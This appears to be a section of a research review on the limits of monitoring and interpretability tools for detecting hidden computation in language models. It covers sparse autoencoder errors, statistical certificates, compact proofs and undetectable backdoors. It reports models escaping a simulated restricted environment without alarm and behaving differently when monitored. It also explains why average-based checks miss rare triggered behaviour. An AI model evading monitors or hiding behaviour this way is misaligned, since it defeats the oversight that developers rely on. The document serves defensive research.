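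In another test, models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost every case in which escape required the most complex actions.

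凤凰网 reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored. Deliberate evasion requires, among other things, that a model can tell when a monitor is present.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Internal monitors could make up for the loss of written reasoning if they can detect the same plans and motives in activations. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

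## Measuring and bounding what a tool discards

The fourth premise is that a shift of computation into the discarded part would go unnoticed. A monitor's score is a poor test of this because it depends only on the part the tool keeps. But if the tool reconstructs activations, developers can compute the discarded part and watch it for changes. They can also try to bound the discarded part's effect on the model, statistically or with a proof that covers every input.

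### The size of the error as an alarm

The safeguard that takes the least compute is to calculate the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² between each activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, and raise an alarm when it is unusually large. A developer could set the threshold so that the error exceeds it on 1% of ordinary activations. Engels and colleagues found that most of the variation in the size of SAE errors can be predicted from the activation, so a more sensitive alarm might flag errors that are much larger than predicted.

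A normal-sized error does not prove that the discarded part is harmless. In the earlier example, one coordinate decides whether the model complies or refuses, and the squared error is exactly 1 either way. Only the error's direction differs, so no threshold on its size could distinguish the two cases.

Even a signal that increases the error may be too weak to detect. Suppose the squared error follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and a hidden yes-or-no signal adds 0.25. An alarm that goes off for 1% of ordinary activations would go off for only about 1.4% of those with the signal. Averaging the error over 1,000 independent tokens would catch the signal about 95% of the time if it were present in all of them, but would be almost useless if it were present in only one.

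### A second dictionary for what the first leaves out

Training a second dictionary on the discarded part gives more information, because it can pick up the error's direction as well as its size. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, did this with a first dictionary that they had trained on four chat models at once. To examine a fifth model, they run the four reference models on the same text, which gives a list of feature strengths z. They then fit a matrix D that predicts the fifth model's activation h from z, and train a small SAE on the remainder:

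r = h − Dz.

Features in this second dictionary represent things about the fifth model that the reference models' features do not predict.

To test the method, Wu and Che fine-tuned versions of the open models Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or arguing that the planets move in Ptolemy's epicycles. They then ranked the second dictionary's features by how much more active they were when a model pursued its objective than on control texts. A feature for the objective came first in all six runs, three for each model. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary trained on a pair of models. Wu and Che think their method did better because the first dictionary had already accounted for common vocabulary and chat phrases, which would otherwise have competed for features.

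The features also seemed to affect behaviour. When the researchers suppressed six of them as the model wrote, the share of answers that pursued the objective fell from 100% to 0%, although some answers became generic.

The size of the error would have been a poor guide here. Mistral with a planted objective had an FVU of only 0.117 on neutral text, while ordinary Qwen had an FVU of 0.53 when it was one of the reference models and 0.73 when it was not. The two models' figures probably come from different calculations, but the gap between Qwen's two figures shows that a large error can simply mean that a model differs from those used to train the dictionary.

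This test was easier than looking for an unknown computation. Wu and Che had examples of the models pursuing their objectives, and used these examples both to train the second dictionary and to rank its features. Without them, an auditor would have to search through thousands of features (ordinary Qwen's second dictionary had 6,723 active ones). The method would also miss any objective that all the reference models share.

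The second dictionary also discards something, leaving about 6% of the remainder's variance unexplained in the tests with planted objectives. If the first dictionary leaves 11.7% of the variance and the second leaves 6% of that, the two together miss about 0.7% of the original variance. The readable yes-or-no signal in the earlier example needed only about 0.5% of the activation's squared length.

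### A statistical certificate

Another approach is to bound how much the discarded part affects the model's predictions, without examining what it contains. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive such a bound in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* They replace the activations at one layer with their SAE reconstructions, call the resulting model a proxy, and compare its next-token predictions with those of the original.

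They measure prediction errors in bits. To stop the loss from becoming infinite, they mix each prediction half and half with a uniform guess over all V tokens in the vocabulary. The loss can then vary only within a range of width

Δ = log₂(1 + V),

which is 15.6 bits for GPT-2 small and 17.0 bits for Llama 3 8B.

They also record which SAE features appear in 2.24 million tokens of calibration text. A restricted version of the proxy can use only the features in this pool. The bound then takes three steps:

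1. On any input, the model's loss is at most the proxy's loss plus the difference between the two. If ε is the average size of this difference, called the reconstruction loss gap, then R(model) ≤ R(proxy) + ε, where R is the average loss.
2. If the pool contains every feature an input needs, the restricted proxy gives the same predictions as the full one. Otherwise, their losses differ by at most Δ. If a share η of inputs needs a feature outside the pool, called support mismatch, then R(proxy) ≤ R(restricted proxy) + Δη.
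3. Nobody knows the true averages, so the researchers measure them on N new samples and add a margin for bad luck. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, gives the size of the margin.

Together, these give

R(model) ≤ R̂ + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N),

where R̂, ε̂ and η̂ are the measured values for the restricted proxy's loss, the loss gap and the mismatch. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the researchers set δ to 0.05. Each sample is a 32-token passage of English web text. The losses below are in bits:

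| Model | Samples | Model's loss | Restricted proxy's loss | Certified bound | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma 2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a bound as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly. All three bounds meet this weak standard. Measuring the model's loss directly gives a tighter bound (5.59 bits for Llama) and doesn't require an SAE. Computing a bound through the SAE tests whether the SAE's reconstructions preserve enough of the model's predictions for the bound to remain informative.

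The Llama result in the table comes from layer 30, near the end of the network. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the measured terms alone add up to between 17.05 and 26.29 bits, which is more than the uniform guess, so extra data could not bring the bound below that level. At layer 4, the proxy and the model agreed on the most likely next token less than 1% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30. These poor results may be partly due to the test, which allowed 64 active features in SAEs designed to use 192. In GPT-2 small, the layer made little difference to the bound.

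The bound also applies only to text like the samples. The certificates were still informative when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, but not when all the tokens were random. The terms of the bound respond to gibberish, but a fluent sentence that looks much more like ordinary text than either test input could trigger a hidden computation.

### Why rare behaviour escapes the certificate

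The most serious limitation is that the certificate concerns average loss. With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the first kind of margin is

Δ√(ln(60)/20,000) ≈ 0.014Δ.

All the margins together come to about 0.044Δ, or 0.75 bits for Llama. Suppose the discarded part contains a computation that changes the model's behaviour on one input in a million. Even if it changes the loss on that input by the maximum, Δ, it shifts the average loss by only 0.000001Δ. The 0.014Δ margin is about 14,000 times larger, so the certificate would look the same with or without the computation.

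The 10,000 samples would have only about a 1% chance of including such an input anyway. Shrinking that margin to 0.000001Δ would take about 2 trillion samples. Yet a service that handles a billion requests a day would encounter the behaviour about a thousand times daily.

Counting failures is more efficient than averaging losses. If a developer checks N random inputs and finds no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. About 3 million samples with no failures would show that failures occur on fewer than one input in a million. But the developer needs a reliable way to recognise a failure, and the samples must resemble real use, because a model that behaves differently on inputs that look like tests could pass all 3 million checks.

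Loss is also an imperfect measure of safety. A model could switch from refusing a request to complying with it and still predict web text just as well. The statistical bounds on components that attribution misses have a similar weakness if their samples do not include the inputs that matter.

### Proofs that cover every input

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has sampled. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of small transformers to prove how accurate the models are. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and its task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 151 models they trained were right 99.92% of the time on average.

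The models that Gross and colleagues studied have about 16.8 million possible inputs, so one can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and would be impossible for a model that reads ordinary text. A compact proof replaces most of this work with reasoning about how the model operates. These models give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them.

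Circuit tests usually fill in the unexplained components with average or substitute values. A proof has to assume the worst, so Gross and colleagues give the unexplained parts whatever values would do the most damage. The table shows how this affects the accuracy they can guarantee:

| Type of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
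| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use low-rank approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Low-rank approximations with a cruder error bound | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The models are the same in every row, and only the proofs differ. The last proof guarantees almost nothing because it allows for errors much larger than the real ones.

Worst-case errors add up faster than typical errors. Suppose 100 unexplained components each push the score of the right answer up or down by 0.1, independently. Their combined effect is typically about 1, because most of the pushes cancel. In the worst case they all push down, for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the model will almost never make a mistake, but a proof has to allow for one unless it shows that the pushes do not line up. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated three matrices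 separately and then multiplied them. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

This strictness is useful against hidden computation. If training moved computation into the part the explanation omits, the proof would still have to account for it, so it could not certify the model as safer than it is. However, a developer cannot tell from a weak guarantee whether the unexplained part contains a dangerous computation or harmless noise.

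Gross and colleagues also prove only average accuracy, so a guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. The guarantee would have to be 100% to rule out every failure. The developer would also have to define "safe" as precisely as "the largest of four numbers", which is much harder for a property like honesty.

### The largest models that proofs have reached

For larger models, the first obstacle is that Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary that uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers at once. If ε(ℓ) is a bound on the error at layer ℓ, then

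ε(ℓ) = K(ℓ) · ε(ℓ−1) + new error at layer ℓ,

where K(ℓ) is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two activations. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and magnifies nothing (K = 1), the bound after 20 layers is 0.2. If every layer can double a difference, it is over 10,000. *BlockCert* (2025) combines errors from separate blocks of a model in much the same way.

In tests on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the crosscoder method gave useful bounds within individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from features that interact within the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such interactions raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Developers may therefore be able to train dictionaries that are easier to prove things about,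 although the ones tested were still far from sufficient.

Proofs about a small region of inputs have reached larger models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the error of SAEs and transcoders on inputs close to a given sentence, such as versions with synonyms swapped in. They draw a region around the corresponding activations, then use a verification program to prove that no coordinate of the error exceeds some δ anywhere in that region. They do this separately for each layer, mostly in GPT-2 but also in newer models as large as Gemma 2 2B.

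In GPT-2, the proven bounds grew in later layers. A search for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the verifier's caution doesn't fully explain the growth. Retraining an SAE with the verifier in the loop reduced its bound by about 90% and left it with fewer active features. Yet only 2 or 3 of a sentence's 20 strongest features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the sentences when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

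A tight enough bound would leave little room for a hidden signal near that sentence, but small errors in many coordinates can add up. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so even if each error is at most 0.1, the error vector could have a length of 2.8. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of local claim, about which tokens a model attends to when its input changes slightly.

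Local proofs don't cover distant inputs, including a trigger that nobody has thought of. Ladner and Althoff hope to link their layer-by-layer proofs into one for a whole model. This requires each layer's region to contain everything the previous layer can produce, but for one GPT-2 layer they tested, the region was about five times too small.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even a tool that discarded nothing might fail to reveal a hidden behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) study backdoors, hidden mechanisms that change a model's output when its input contains a secret trigger. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one.

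Their first result applies to any classifier, but only if the tester can do no more than run the model and look at its outputs. The second holds even if the tester can inspect all the weights and training data, but it covers only certain simple learning methods that rely on random features. Both results assume that certain problems from cryptography have no efficient solution, and that a malicious trainer holds a secret key and controls either the finished model or the random numbers used in training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) strengthens the guarantee to cover testers with unlimited computing power.

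These theorems rule out a general method that finds every hidden behaviour by inspecting a model. They do not rule out recognising a trigger when it arrives, which is closer to what a monitor does. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no function f and a distribution of inputs.
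2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces f with a function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can test whether an input is the trigger by using the function's answers on other inputs to predict its answer on that one. If many such predictions mostly disagree with the actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. With unlimited computing power, this works almost every time if ε, the fraction of inputs on which the altered function differs from the original, is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the functions the attacker can choose from, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which those functions can produce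 every possible pattern of answers.

The fewer inputs the attacker changes, the more reliably this defender can use the unchanged inputs to infer what the original function would have done on the changed ones. Such rare changes do defeat the statistical certificate.

With realistic computing power, whether efficient defence is possible depends on the kind of function. Christiano and colleagues prove that it is possible for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but impossible, under cryptographic assumptions, for general circuits of moderate size. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence is faster than learning, so a defender does not always have to relearn the whole function.

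The random trigger is essential to these results. If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy.

### Does ordinary training meet these assumptions?

Ordinary training involves no malicious trainer or secret key, and nothing in the process optimizes for cryptographic secrecy. An AI system that helped write the training code could in principle control the random numbers or the weights, but that would be sabotage rather than a side effect of optimization pressure.

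Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a hidden condition cannot have cryptographic protection if it enters the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can install the condition from a set of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can recover it by running the same training procedure. A condition too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the original training to install.

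Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using conditions on lists of 16 numbers. When the condition depended on one secret position in the list, the trained models followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, the models and the defender did no better than chance. The models memorised many of their training examples but did not learn a rule that worked on new ones.

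The theorem does not directly cover a model that develops a hidden behaviour by itself, because nobody chose a condition and labelled examples with it. The reasoning still suggests that a detector as powerful as the model should be able to learn any behaviour the model learned through ordinary training. Linear probes and fixed sets of SAE features are much weaker than that, so the result offers no assurance about them. Christiano and colleagues' assumption of a random trigger is also doubtful here, since a model would be more likely to misbehave when doing so benefits it, such as when it detects no monitor.

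The defender's main difficulty is getting labelled examples. In another experiment, Kaneko used conditions that required up to ten particular strings to appear in the text. The defender searched the altered model for likely triggers and labelled inputs by how the model responded, rather than being given correct labels. With one or two strings, this worked about as well as correct labels. With three to eight, it took more examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact response that the backdoor produced, which a developer looking for an unknown behaviour would not know.
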